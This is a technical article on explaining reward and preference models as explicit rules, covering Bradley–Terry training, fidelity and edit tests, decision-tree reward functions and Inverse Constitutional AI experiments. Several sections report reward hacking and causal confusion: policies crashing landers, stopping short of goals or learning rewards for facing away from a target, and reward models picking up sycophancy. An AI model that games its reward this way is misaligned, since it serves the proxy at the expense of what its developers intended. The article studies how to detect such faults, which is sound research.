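# Interpreting learned reward and preference models by summarising them as explicit rules

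## What reward models learn and what it means to summarise them as rules

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score for the response's quality. Developers of chat assistants train reward models on large collections of human choices between pairs of responses, then use the scores to train the assistant itself. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If one answer gets 2.0 and another gets 1.0, the first may have scored higher because it is more accurate, longer or more flattering, and the scores alone don't show which.

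Several research groups have tried to supply the missing reasons by summarising a reward model, or the human choices behind it, as a short list of written criteria such as "prefer the answer that includes working code". Authors call such a list a rubric, a set of principles or a constitution. The last term comes from Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model gives feedback according to written principles. "Rule list" is a neutral name for all of these. A rule list is useful only if it accurately describes what it summarises, and much of the difficulty is in deciding what that is and how to check the list against it.

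### From choices to scores

Reward models learn from preference data. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues describe the usual record in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) as a prompt, two responses from language models, and a label showing which response an annotator chose. The annotator may be a paid rater, a domain expert or another AI system. Most records give no reason for the choice, and many omit how strong the preference was. Some annotators give ratings, say from 1 to 5, but the most common practice is to keep only which response was preferred, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Meta trained Llama 2's reward model with an extra term for the strength of the preference, then dropped the term for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk at larger scale.

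The choice of pairs also limits what the labels can show. If both responses to every prompt are equally polite, no number of labels will show whether annotators care about politeness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that rejected responses may come from the same model as the chosen ones, an earlier version of it, a deliberately adversarial generator or human writers, and that the source determines which distinctions a reward model can learn.

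To build the reward model, developers take a language model and attach a small layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single number, $r$. They usually fit this number with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, it sets

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

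If a reward model gives two responses scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is 1.0, and the model predicts that an annotator will choose the first response with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the annotator chose the first response and 1.31 if they chose the second. In the second case, the next training step narrows the gap between the two scores. Over many pairs, training moves the scores towards values that make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

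Scores of 7.0 and 6.0 would give the same 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. Adding a different constant to the scores under each prompt would not change any predicted choice either. We therefore cannot tell from the preference data whether 2.0 is a good score in general, and a rule list drawn from comparisons can only explain why one response outscores another to the same prompt.

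Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that the Bradley–Terry formula is stricter than necessary for a reward model. They say a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, which an ordinary binary classifier can learn to do. The right order is enough for picking the best of several candidate answers, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the score. The policy, which is the model being trained, writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's weights to make well-scored responses more likely, with larger adjustments for responses that score further from the average. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting too far from a frozen copy of the original model.

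Lambert calls the reward model a proxy objective because it only imperfectly matches what people want. Where the two differ, the policy can earn more reward without giving better responses, which is called reward hacking. Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI warn in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (2026) that reward models trained on large, noisy datasets pick up sycophancy and superficial preferences about style, and that training a policy against such a model exaggerates them. A readable summary of the reward model would let developers find these problems before they train the policy.

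### What a rule list can be true of

A rule list can describe the annotators' reasons for choosing, the labels they produced, or the reward model trained on those labels. These can differ greatly, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of answers to medical questions and always choose the answer with fewer errors, which is also the longer answer in 80 of the pairs. The reward model trained on these labels cannot check medical facts and has learned to favour longer answers instead.

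The rule "prefer the answer with fewer errors" then describes the annotators' reasons and matches all 100 labels. It does not describe how the reward model chooses, although the two pick the same response in 80 pairs. The reward model follows the rule "prefer the longer answer", which matches 80 labels even though no annotator had it in mind.

Findeis and colleagues found something similar when they extracted rule lists from AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons with human labels. Some of the lists included a preference for verbose or redundant responses. The labels do tend to favour such responses, but Findeis and colleagues doubt that the annotators consciously followed any such rule.

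Asking annotators for their reasons is of limited help. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which some annotators wrote down why they chose a response. For each of 5,000 pairs, a language model compared the written explanation with four properties that the paper's method had detected in the pair without using the explanations. At least one property matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random properties that the method had not detected in the pair. This suggests the method does find properties that annotators recognise as reasons. The cases without a match are hard to interpret, because the explanations are often brief and people are not good at reporting their own reasoning.

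Reward models also don't reproduce their training labels perfectly, partly because annotators disagree and make mistakes. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on each of several datasets of subjective conversation and measured how well it predicted held-out labels. The average AUC was 0.766, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, so even a fully accurate description of these reward models would describe the labels only moderately well.

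Sodhi and colleagues trained a system to write rubrics, once against a reward model's choices and once against the raw user labels. They report held-out accuracies of about 76% for the first kind of rubric and about 64% for the second. They attribute the difference to the reward model smoothing over noise in the labels, which leaves a cleaner signal to summarise. They do not state which labels they used to score the second kind, so the gap could mean that raw labels are harder to reproduce or that a rubric fitted to them describes the reward model less well. Either way, it would be a mistake to present a rubric for the reward model as a rubric for the user labels, or the reverse.

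Computer scientists made the same distinction in the 1990s, when they began to extract rules and trees from neural networks. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a network and grows a decision tree to imitate its outputs. They reported accuracy (how often the tree is right) separately from fidelity (how often the tree and the network agree). On one task, recognising a kind of DNA sequence, the tree reached 87.6% accuracy and 85.7% fidelity, so it was right slightly more often than it agreed with the network.

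### The judge that applies the rules

Unlike a decision tree, which a computer can run without any interpretation, a rule such as "prefer the more helpful answer" requires a judgement about which answer is more helpful. With thousands of pairs, that judgement usually comes from an LLM judge, a language model that receives instructions, a prompt and two responses, and replies with the better one. Lambert reprints an influential set of instructions from MT-Bench, an evaluation of chat models. Under these instructions, the judge should consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and ignore the length and order of the responses. Researchers apply a rule list by writing the rules into the judge's instructions.

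This leaves the judge considerable room for interpretation. Findeis and colleagues point out that the rules may be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, and that results can change with the exact wording of the prompt. A bigger problem is that the judge already has preferences of its own. Its developers have trained it to produce answers that people like, so it will match a large share of human labels even without any rules.

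In another invented example, a judge picks the same response as the annotators in 70 of 100 pairs without rules, and in 76 with a rule list. The rules add 6 points, so the 76% figure alone is not evidence that the list captures about three-quarters of what the annotators wanted.

Those 6 points are a net gain. The rules may have corrected 6 of the judge's errors and introduced none, or corrected 15 and introduced 9. In the second case, the gain is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 5 points. The judge missed 30 pairs without the rules, so no list could have added more than 30 points, and a rule the judge already follows adds nothing, however accurately it describes the annotators. A small gain is therefore weak evidence against a list, and high agreement is similarly weak evidence in its favour.

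Findeis and colleagues avoided the ceiling by reversing every label in AlpacaEval, so that the judge would get most of them wrong without rules. They extracted rules from half of the dataset and tested them on the other 324 pairs. The judge matched 34% of the reversed labels without rules and 61% with them. Its own preferences can't explain this 27-point gain, because they mostly favoured the original labels. Agreement still depends heavily on the judge as well as the rule list. In a smaller version of the experiment, GPT-4o wrote the lists and could follow them, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same lists.

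### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how well a rule list matches what it summarises. Researchers measure it in several ways, so a fidelity figure means little without the name of the measure.

Agreement is the share of response pairs on which a judge given the rule list picks the same response as the labels or the reward model. Findeis and colleagues define their task as finding the list of at most $n$ rules that gives the highest agreement. Agreement ignores how strongly the reward model prefers one response to the other, so a list can lead the judge to the right response in every pair and still misrepresent how much weight the reward model gives each criterion. Added agreement, such as the 6 points above, is the judge's agreement when given the rule list minus its agreement without the list.

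A single rule also needs a measure of coverage, the share of pairs to which it applies. In AlpacaEval, the rule "prefer the response with a numbered list" picks the winner in 73.4% of the pairs where it applies, but it applies to only 12.2% of pairs, or about 79 of 648.

Movva and colleagues avoid the judge's preferences by a different route. They fit a simple statistical model, a logistic regression, that predicts the labels from the properties their method has detected, and they compare its performance with that of an uninterpretable "black-box" model on the same labels. The share of the black-box model's predictive signal is

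$$\frac{\text{AUC of the readable properties} - 0.5}{\text{AUC of the black-box model} - 0.5}$$

Subtracting 0.5 from each AUC removes what guessing would achieve. The readable properties average an AUC of 0.672 and the reward models 0.766, and the reported share of signal is 67%. (Dividing the two averages after the subtraction gives 65%; the difference presumably comes from averaging over datasets.) Measured against the text embeddings from which the properties came, the share rises to 84%. The properties are the same in both comparisons, but the embeddings score lower than the reward models, so a share of signal should always be reported with the name of the black-box model.

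Movva and colleagues also use "fidelity" in a narrower sense, to mean the correlation between their method's detection of a property and a language model's recognition of it from a written description. A high correlation shows that the description fits the property, but the property may still have no influence on anyone's choices.

### Predicting a choice and naming its cause

Agreement, added agreement and share of signal all measure prediction, not causation. In the invented medical example, length predicts 80 of the 100 labels but caused none of them. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the properties they find correlate with annotators' choices but may not have caused them. They add that a model trained on the data can learn such a property anyway. In a reward model, a property that only coincided with the labels can then influence the scores. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that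 several different rule lists may fit the same data equally well.

How much this matters depends on how the rule is used. A rule that predicts well may be enough for labelling more pairs of the same kind. It is a poor basis for forecasting what a policy will do in training, because the policy can change one property without changing the others. For example, it can make its answers longer without correcting any errors. In the original pairs, long answers were mostly also the accurate ones, so those pairs are little evidence of how the reward model will score longer answers with the same errors.

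An edit test checks whether a property causes the reward to change. The researcher edits a response so that it gains or loses the property, then checks whether the reward moves as the rule predicts. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) run the test in both directions. They add the property to the lower-scoring response of a pair, which should raise its reward, and remove it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower it. The test suits reward models because scoring one more response takes very little computation. It is much harder to apply to the labels in a finished dataset, because annotators would have to return to judge the edited text.

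With He and colleagues' best-performing explainer, the explanations predicted the reward model's choice 91.56% of the time, but only 48.44% of the individual properties named in them passed both edits. Some of the failures may come from the editing. A language model that rewrites an answer to sound less confident may also shorten it or state a fact less precisely, and the reward then reflects all of the changes. He and colleagues instruct the rewriter to preserve unrelated content as far as possible, which reduces the problem without removing it. Even so, a high prediction score clearly cannot replace an edit test.

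## Reward functions learned as decision trees

A reward model that is itself a set of rules needs no separate summary, so there is no fidelity to measure. Bewley and Lecue (2022) trained such models in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, using a small decision tree to produce every score. This early work deals with simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, rather than language. It is still a useful starting point because it shows that people can read a reward model in full and find that it rewards the wrong thing.

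In these tasks, a policy controls a vehicle or other object for a fixed number of time steps. At each step it receives the state, such as a car's position and speed, and chooses an action, such as a steering angle. The record of states and actions is called a trajectory. Annotators watch two trajectories and say which is better, much as they would compare two responses from a chat assistant. The reward model scores each step separately, and adding these scores gives the trajectory's total.

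### A tree with three leaves

Bewley and Lecue illustrate the idea with one state variable and one action variable, each between 0 and 1. The tree first tests whether the state is at least 0.5. If so, it tests whether the action is at least 0.6. Each route through the tests ends in a leaf, which holds a reward, so the tree amounts to three rules:

- If the state is below 0.5, the reward is −1, whatever the action.
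- If the state is at least 0.5 and the action is below 0.6, the reward is 0.
- If the state is at least 0.5 and the action is at least 0.6, the reward is 1.

An invented trajectory of four steps would score as follows:

| Step | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |

The total is 1. The large action in step 1 earns nothing because the tree does not test the action when the state is below 0.5.

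Exactly one rule applies to each step, so the rules cover every case and cannot contradict each other. They need no LLM judge and, unlike Craven and Shavlik's trees, they do not imitate a neural network.

### From preferences to a tree

Finding the best tree for a set of preferences in one step would take too much computation, so Bewley and Lecue split the problem into stages.

The algorithm first estimates a fitness for each whole trajectory. An annotator's label, $y_{ij}$, is a number from 0.1 to 0.9 that represents the probability that trajectory $i$ is better than trajectory $j$. The algorithm looks for fitness values $\mu$ that satisfy

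$$\mu_i - \mu_j \approx \Phi^{-1}(y_{ij})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. A label of 0.5 calls for no difference in fitness, and a label of 0.9 calls for a difference of about 1.28. The labels rarely agree perfectly, so the algorithm picks the values with the smallest total squared error. This is a version of Thurstone's model, an older relative of Bradley–Terry. Bewley and Lecue tried Bradley–Terry first, but found that one mistaken label could reorder much of the ranking.

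The next stage divides each trajectory's fitness among its steps. The preferences don't show which steps made a trajectory good, so every step gets an equal share. The reward of leaf $x$ is the average share of the steps that fall in it:

$$r_x = \frac{\sum_i N_{xi}\,\mu_i/T}{\sum_i N_{xi}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in a trajectory and $N_{xi}$ is the number of steps that trajectory $i$ spends in the leaf. Suppose two four-step trajectories have fitness 2 and −2, so each step has a share of 0.5 in the first and −0.5 in the second. A leaf with three steps from the first and one from the second gets a reward of (1.5 − 0.5)/4 = 0.25. Because every step in a trajectory gets the same share, a useless step in a good trajectory counts as much as the step that made it good.

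The algorithm then grows the tree one split at a time. At each step it tries every leaf, every state or action variable and every threshold that occurs in the data, and makes the split that most reduces the squared differences between the steps' shares and their leaf's reward. The procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best immediate split without looking ahead. The tree can grow to a maximum of 100 leaves.

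A tree that large would be hard to read and would fit accidents in the labels. The algorithm therefore undoes the splits one at a time, until a single leaf is left, and keeps the size $m$ that minimises

$$\text{labelling loss}(m) + \alpha m$$

The labelling loss measures how badly the tree reproduces the preferences, and $\alpha$ is the penalty for each leaf. Bewley and Lecue set $\alpha$ to 0.01, so a tree with 20 leaves beats one with 9 only if its loss is lower by more than 0.11. They report that the final tree was sometimes quite sensitive to this setting, so the number of rules depends partly on the researchers' choice of $\alpha$.

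### Results with synthetic and human labels

Bewley and Lecue tested the algorithm on four tasks. In Pendulum, the policy must swing a pendulum upright and hold it there, and in LunarLander it must land a craft gently on a pad. FoodLava is a maze with "food" in one corner and "lava" along one side. In RoboCar, the policy drives a car around obstacles to a goal. Each task already has a hand-written reward function, which they used as the true measure of success.

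For each task, 600 to 620 preference labels, about an hour of work for one person, were enough to build a tree. In the first experiment, a program labelled pairs of trajectories by comparing their true rewards. The trajectories came from a "pilot" policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the trees matched the pilot on Pendulum and RoboCar and did slightly worse on LunarLander and FoodLava. The FoodLava tree had only 9 leaves.

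Next, 62 people each compared ten pairs per task. The method again worked well on LunarLander and Pendulum, with results only slightly below those from synthetic labels, but it failed on FoodLava and RoboCar. Bewley and Lecue acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair to the human labels. With synthetic labels, the algorithm chose pairs that would help it correct the current tree, while the survey used randomly chosen pairs.

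In FoodLava, the tree gave a large positive reward to the whole upper third of the maze. Most of the pilot's trajectories that reached this area went on to the food, so dividing fitness equally gave the area credit for reaching the food later. The new policy solved most of the maze and then stopped short of the food. Bewley and Lecue call this causal confusion.

A different failure occurred when one of the two researchers, as the only annotator, labelled trajectories while the policy was still learning. In the first LunarLander run, the algorithm stopped changing the tree after 100 trajectories. The tree rewarded being close to the ground regardless of speed, so the policy learned to descend too fast and crash. The policy scored high on the learned reward while its true performance fell, which is reward hacking.

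In a second run, the annotator spread the same number of labels over 190 trajectories. The new tree rewarded slow descent and penalised downward speeds above 0.55, and the landings became softer. An annotator can only object to fast landings after seeing them, so the timing of the labels mattered as well as their number.

### How the tree exposed a misaligned reward

The table below gives all eight leaves of the RoboCar tree from the human survey. Bearing is the direction of the goal relative to the car, in radians. At 0 the car faces the goal, and at values near 3.14 or −3.14 it faces away.

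| Distance to goal | Vertical position | Bearing | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.16 | any | any | 0.613 |
| 1.16 to 5.84 | any | any | 0.047 |
| 5.84 or more | 1.68 or more | any | −0.565 |
| 5.84 or more | below −1.64 | any | −0.458 |
| 5.84 or more | −1.64 to 1.68 | 2.18 or more | 0.254 |
| 5.84 or more | −1.64 to 1.68 | below −2.15 | 0.149 |
| 5.84 or more | −1.64 to 1.68 | −2.15 to −0.676 | −0.410 |
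| 5.84 or more | −1.64 to 1.68 | −0.676 to 2.18 | −0.050 |

The first two rows are sensible because they reward the car for being near the goal, but the rest are not. Far from the goal, the car loses reward if it leaves a narrow horizontal corridor, and within the corridor it earns reward only by facing away from the goal.

Two episodes from late in training, both in the top 10% by learned reward, show how much this matters. In one, the car spent 104 of its 200 steps within 1.16 of the goal. Multiplying the number of steps in each leaf by the leaf's reward and adding the results gives about 63. In the other, the car drove straight ahead for all 200 steps with the goal behind it, and the total is about 51.

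Bewley and Lecue trace the bad rules to the pilot's trajectories. The car always started in the middle facing right, so it most often reached goals that were straight ahead, and successful trajectories rarely left the corridor. They attribute the bearing rules to the obstacles. Successful cars often first turned away from the goal to get around an obstacle, while unsuccessful ones drove directly at the goal and got stuck for many steps, so most steps spent far from the goal but facing it came from bad trajectories.

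The rule that rewards the car for facing away is part of the reward model, so no edit test is needed to establish that the model uses it. Reading the rule does not show whether the annotators wanted this or why the rule arose, and Bewley and Lecue had to know how the simulation worked to answer those questions. The car's odd behaviour had already shown that something was wrong, so here the tree helped more with diagnosis than with early warning.

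### What a small tree costs

In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) compared trees with neural networks on three aircraft-handling tasks, using up to 1,000 synthetic preferences. They also changed how the tree grows, choosing the split that most reduces the number of preferences the tree gets wrong. This is closer to the aim than reducing the spread of the shares.

They scored each reward model by the performance lost when a policy used it instead of the true reward, as a fraction of the loss from acting at random, so zero means no loss. On the three tasks, the median was 0.12, 0.04 and 0.05 for the new trees and 0.00, −0.03 and 0.01 for neural networks. Trees grown the original way did worse than the new ones on all three, with a loss of 0.28 on the first. Trees of around 20 leaves came close to the networks, though the gap varied by task.

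On two of the tasks, the new trees predicted the direction of preferences better than the networks did, but still produced worse policies.

The researchers also examined a 17-leaf tree for a task in which one aircraft chases another. The tree had correctly learned to give low reward below an altitude of 50, but it had missed the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft, and its lowest distance threshold was 43.3. To find the source of the altitude rule, Bewley and colleagues looked up the preferences between trajectories that entered the low-altitude leaf and trajectories that entered the neighbouring one. All 49 favoured the trajectory that stayed out of the low-altitude leaf. Being able to trace a rule back to individual labels is an advantage over neural networks, which spread the influence of each label over all of their weights.

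### Differentiable trees

These trees all relied on a few variables the researchers had defined by hand. Kalra and Brown wanted trees that could work from raw images. They presented *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in 2024.

In a differentiable tree, each test takes all of the inputs $\mathbf{x}$ and returns a probability of going left:

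$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}}$$

The weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$ are learned, and $\beta$ controls how sharp the decision is. The "soft" reward is the average of the leaves' rewards, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. Because this average changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can fit the whole tree at once using the Bradley–Terry loss.

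Every leaf contributes to the soft reward, so it is no longer a readable rule. Kalra and Brown therefore also tried a "hard" reward, which comes only from the most probable leaf. Suppose a tree has one test and two leaves, worth 1 and 0. If the probability of reaching the first leaf is 70%, the soft reward is 0.7 and the hard reward is 1.

The clearest result came from CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole without leaving its track. The synthetic labels depended on the pole's angle and the cart's position, but in the training data the pole nearly always fell before the cart ran off the track. The four-leaf tree learned to reward a nearly upright pole but had no clear test for the cart's position.

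Policies trained on the hard reward got a perfect score of 200 from the usual starting position. From the edge of the track, they averaged 7.7, compared with 172.0 for policies trained on the true reward. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, because nothing looks wrong until conditions change. Kalra and Brown could see the missing test in the tree before training any policy. A neural-network reward model had the same fault, and policies trained on it averaged 20.7, but they had to train those policies to discover it.

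Trees also worked on small grids of handwritten digits, where the reward for entering a square was the value of its digit. For the digits 0 to 3, a tree with four leaves was readable. Maps of the pixels that influenced each test showed, for example, the upright stroke of a 1. Policies reached 98.1% of the best possible reward with the soft version of the tree and 95.3% with the hard version, compared with 99.5% for a neural network. For the digits 0 to 9, the tree had 16 leaves, and Kalra and Brown found it hard to interpret its decisions, although policies still reached 97.3% with the soft version and 92.9% with the hard one.

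Performance dropped most on two Atari games. Policies trained on the best tree for each game averaged 29.3 on Breakout and 94.9 on Beam Rider, compared with 48.9 and 254.9 for policies trained on a neural network. These averages leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs. Both trees used the soft reward. Kalra and Brown suspect that hard rewards change too rarely to guide learning in complex games.

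Sorting game images by the branch each one took could still reveal faults. The Beam Rider tree gave no reward for images in which the player had just destroyed an enemy. The screen flashes yellow at that moment, but it also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, and the tree apparently treated the two alike. The resulting policies, like those trained on the neural network, hid at one side of the screen and never fired.

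### Why text needs something else

These trees can be interpreted only if people can recognise their inputs. "Distance to goal below 1.16" is a readable rule because someone defined distance to goal before training began. Even the pixel weights in a differentiable tree can be viewed as a picture. But a reward model for text works from an embedding, a long list of numbers that have no individual names. A reader would learn nothing about the response from a split such as "number 1,204 is at least 0.31", even though it is as exact as a split on distance. Kalra and Brown left language-model rewards to future work.

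One way to avoid this problem is to create named inputs first. Li (2025) fine-tuned an existing reward model with 27 billion parameters to rate responses on several qualities, then fitted a decision tree that predicts human preferences from the ratings. Li reported state-of-the-art results at the time on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. In a related analysis, human judgements depended very little on verbosity, while some language models' judgements depended on it heavily.

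The splits in Li's tree are readable, but the ratings come from a large neural network, so the tree cannot show why a response got a low rating for a given quality. It also cannot split on a quality that nobody chose to rate. Compositional preference models have the same limits, though they use regression weights instead of a tree to combine named features. Inverse Constitutional AI replaces the fixed list of qualities with criteria that a language model proposes in ordinary language, but it needs an LLM judge to apply them.

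## Inverse Constitutional AI, which extracts rules from preference data

Findeis and colleagues presented Inverse Constitutional AI at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

The name refers to Constitutional AI, which works in the opposite direction, from written principles to a trained model. Kostolansky (2024), an MIT master's thesis also titled *Inverse Constitutional AI*, describes the procedure. A language model answers a prompt, criticises its answer according to the principles and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. The model then ranks new answers, and the developers use the rankings to train a reward model, which they use to train the language model. The original constitution had only 16 principles, which people wrote before training began.

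Findeis and colleagues start with the choices and look for a constitution that would reproduce them. Formally, they want the rule list $c$ that achieves

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |c|\le n$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the original labels, $p_M(c)$ for the labels that a judge $M$ gives when it follows the list, and $n$ for the largest number of rules allowed. The paper describes this as compression, because a few sentences replace hundreds of labels and the judge tries to recover the labels from the sentences. The judge is part of the formula, so the best list for one judge may not be the best for another.

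### The five steps

Nobody can search through every possible list of sentences. The algorithm instead collects candidate rules, tests each one separately and keeps the best.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 pairs of responses, and one prompt asks how to descale a kettle. Response A gives four steps and the exact amount of white vinegar. Response B explains how limescale forms and recommends vinegar at the end. The annotator chose A.

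**Generate.** The algorithm prompts a language model with both responses and the annotator's choice to produce the most likely rules behind that choice, each in ten words or fewer. It uses two prompts, one of which says that the annotator was looking for bad responses. Without that prompt, the model proposes few unflattering rules. For the kettle pair, the model might propose "gives step-by-step instructions", "includes exact amounts", "mentions white vinegar" and "sounds cold and impersonal".

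Other preference pairs produce near-duplicates of a candidate rule, such as "provides clear steps". The algorithm turns every candidate into an embedding and groups similar ones with k-means, a standard clustering method.

**Subsample.** It picks one rule at random from each group. In this example, "gives step-by-step instructions" survives and "provides clear steps" does not.

The algorithm then tests the rules by giving a language model all 100 pairs without their labels. For each pair, the model classifies each rule as favouring A, favouring B or not applying. The algorithm compares these votes with the labels.

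**Filter.** The algorithm discards rules that are wrong more often than right, and rules that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of correct votes minus the number of wrong ones, and keeps the top $n$. With $n = 2$, the invented example could end like this:

| "Select the response that..." | Correct | Wrong | Does not apply | Net | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
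| gives step-by-step instructions | 28 | 12 | 60 | +16 | kept |
| is longer | 50 | 42 | 8 | +8 | kept |
| includes exact amounts | 9 | 3 | 88 | +6 | ranked too low |
| mentions white vinegar | 2 | 0 | 98 | +2 | applies too rarely |
| sounds cold and impersonal | 27 | 33 | 40 | −6 | wrong too often |

The rule about length came from another pair and is correct in only 54% of the pairs where it applies. It ranks above the rule about exact amounts, which is correct in 75%, because it applies to far more pairs. If the annotator chose the kettle answer for its exact amounts, the final list no longer includes that reason.

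When the finished list is evaluated, the judge receives all the rules at once and chooses a response. It is instructed to follow the rules where they apply and otherwise to choose at random. The list doesn't weight the rules or specify what to do when two of them conflict. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that, with their general-purpose instructions, the judge relies on what it has learned about human preferences where the rules don't give an answer.

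### What the experiments measured

The table gives average agreement over six runs. "Same pairs" means that the researchers tested the list on the pairs it came from.

| Labels | Pairs used to extract rules | Pairs used to test | Judge alone | Judge with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, "orthogonal" | 30 | same pairs | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Synthetic, "aligned" | 30 | same pairs | 100% | 92.2% |
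| Synthetic, "unaligned" | 30 | same pairs | 0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval, original | 65 | 65 | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 65 | 65 | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 324 | 324 | 33.8% | 61.5% |
| Chatbot Arena, user A | 12 | same pairs | 83.3% | 93.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, user B | 9 | same pairs | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| PRISM, group A | 30 | same pairs | 58.3% | 77.2% |
| PRISM, group B | 80 | same pairs | 57.1% | 61.5% |

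GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge for the synthetic sets and GPT-4o for the others.

The labels in each synthetic set follow three known rules, with ten pairs per rule. The orthogonal rules cover topics on which a language model should have no strong view, such as cats versus dogs. The aligned rules favour truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the unaligned set reverses those labels. The method recovered much of the content of these rules. For example, the best orthogonal list included a rule to select "the response that features a cat instead of a dog".

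The paper also seems to misstate one of its three orthogonal rules. Findeis and colleagues describe the rule as choosing green over blue, but the best extracted list says to choose blue. That list matched 96.7% of the labels, which would be impossible if it had the colour wrong, because colour decides a third of the pairs. The labels therefore probably favoured blue.

On this set, agreement rose from 52% with one rule to 75% with three and 87% with five. Ten rules reached only 90%. Three perfectly worded rules would have been enough, but some of the extracted ones were useless. One was to choose the response that mentions a specific flavour, although both responses mentioned one.

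### Why AlpacaEval's original labels are a weak test

On the original AlpacaEval labels, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators in 72.6% of pairs without rules and 68.5% with rules. Findeis and colleagues consider this roughly equal to the judge's normal performance, with the addition of a readable explanation. They suggest that GPT-4o does slightly worse with rules because it focuses on the list and misses finer distinctions it would otherwise make. They call a short list of rules a lossy compression, and some labels may be impossible to recover from it.

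But the 68.5% is hardly evidence that the explanation is right, because a list that rarely changed the judge's choices would also score about 70%, whatever the rules were.

The lists suggest that something like this happened. The list with the highest agreement on the test pairs starts with a rule to select the response that "includes redundant information". Findeis and colleagues later tested a nearly identical rule on all 648 AlpacaEval pairs. It applied to only 7.3% of them, or about 47, and picked the winner in 44.7% of those, so the judge evidently did well for other reasons.

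The rules extracted from the reversed labels included choosing answers that had nonsensical logic or lacked depth. The large gain on those labels shows that the judge was using the list.

It is less clear that the judge used the content of each rule. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few rules of this kind may put the judge into an "opposite persona", in which it reverses its normal preferences even on pairs that no rule covers. When they reversed the judge's normal answers in the smaller test, agreement was 72.3%, compared with 66.4% for the rules. A list could therefore improve agreement mostly by conveying "choose the worse answer", with little contribution from the details of its rules.

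The best of these lists also worked with judges from another company. With it, Claude 3 Opus rose from 24.2% to 58.9% and Claude 3 Haiku from 36.9% to 59.7%, while GPT-4o reached 70.0%. These results show that GPT-4o is not the only model that can use the list, but a general instruction to choose the worse answer would also work across models.

### Individual users and regional groups

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two models. Findeis and colleagues chose two visitors with different preferences and extracted three rules for each. One visitor had left 12 labels and the other 9, too few to hold any back for testing.

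The gains are about one label for user A and half a label for user B, averaged over the runs. Some of the rules come close to describing single pairs, such as "provides context about the word 'plagiarism'" in user A's best list. The lists could be useful for summarising what a person has already chosen, but they are very little evidence about what the person would choose next.

The PRISM dataset contains conversations on values and controversial topics, with labels from people in many countries. Its creators had noticed that annotators born in one region (group A) ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high and that annotators born in another (group B) ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low, but they had not explained why. To look for an explanation, Findeis and colleagues extracted rules from 30 pairs in which group A chose Mistral-7b, and from 80 in which group B rejected Llama-2-7b.

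Group A's lists repeatedly favoured concise answers, while group B's were more varied and often favoured detailed ones. Each list worked best on its own group's labels. On the other group's labels, group A's lists scored 37.9% and group B's 50.0%, both worse than the judge without rules.

This is a plausible explanation, but the selection of pairs makes it hard to test. Mistral-7b won all 30 of group A's pairs, so any property that sets its answers apart would look like a group preference. If its answers are usually shorter, "prefer concise answers" would fit these pairs even if the annotators liked the answers for their content. A fairer test would use group A's choices between other models. Findeis and colleagues warn that several explanations may fit a group's preferences, so someone could pick whichever one suits a prejudice.

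A separate experiment did use held-out pairs. Inverse Constitutional AI extracted one list of rules from 100 choices of the more helpful answer and another from 100 choices of the less harmful one, and each list was tested on 1,000 new pairs. The judge did better with either list than without rules on new pairs of the same kind, but neither list transferred well to the other kind.

### Testing rules is the step that matters most

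Findeis and colleagues also removed parts of the algorithm to see what each contributed. Agreement dropped the most when they replaced testing and filtering with a random choice of rules. It fell from 86.7% to 51.7% on the orthogonal set, from 92.2% to 69.4% on the aligned set, from 84.4% to 31.1% on the unaligned set, and from 66.4% to 40.8% on AlpacaEval's reversed labels. A language model can easily write a plausible reason for any single choice, but most of those reasons do not hold for the rest of the data.

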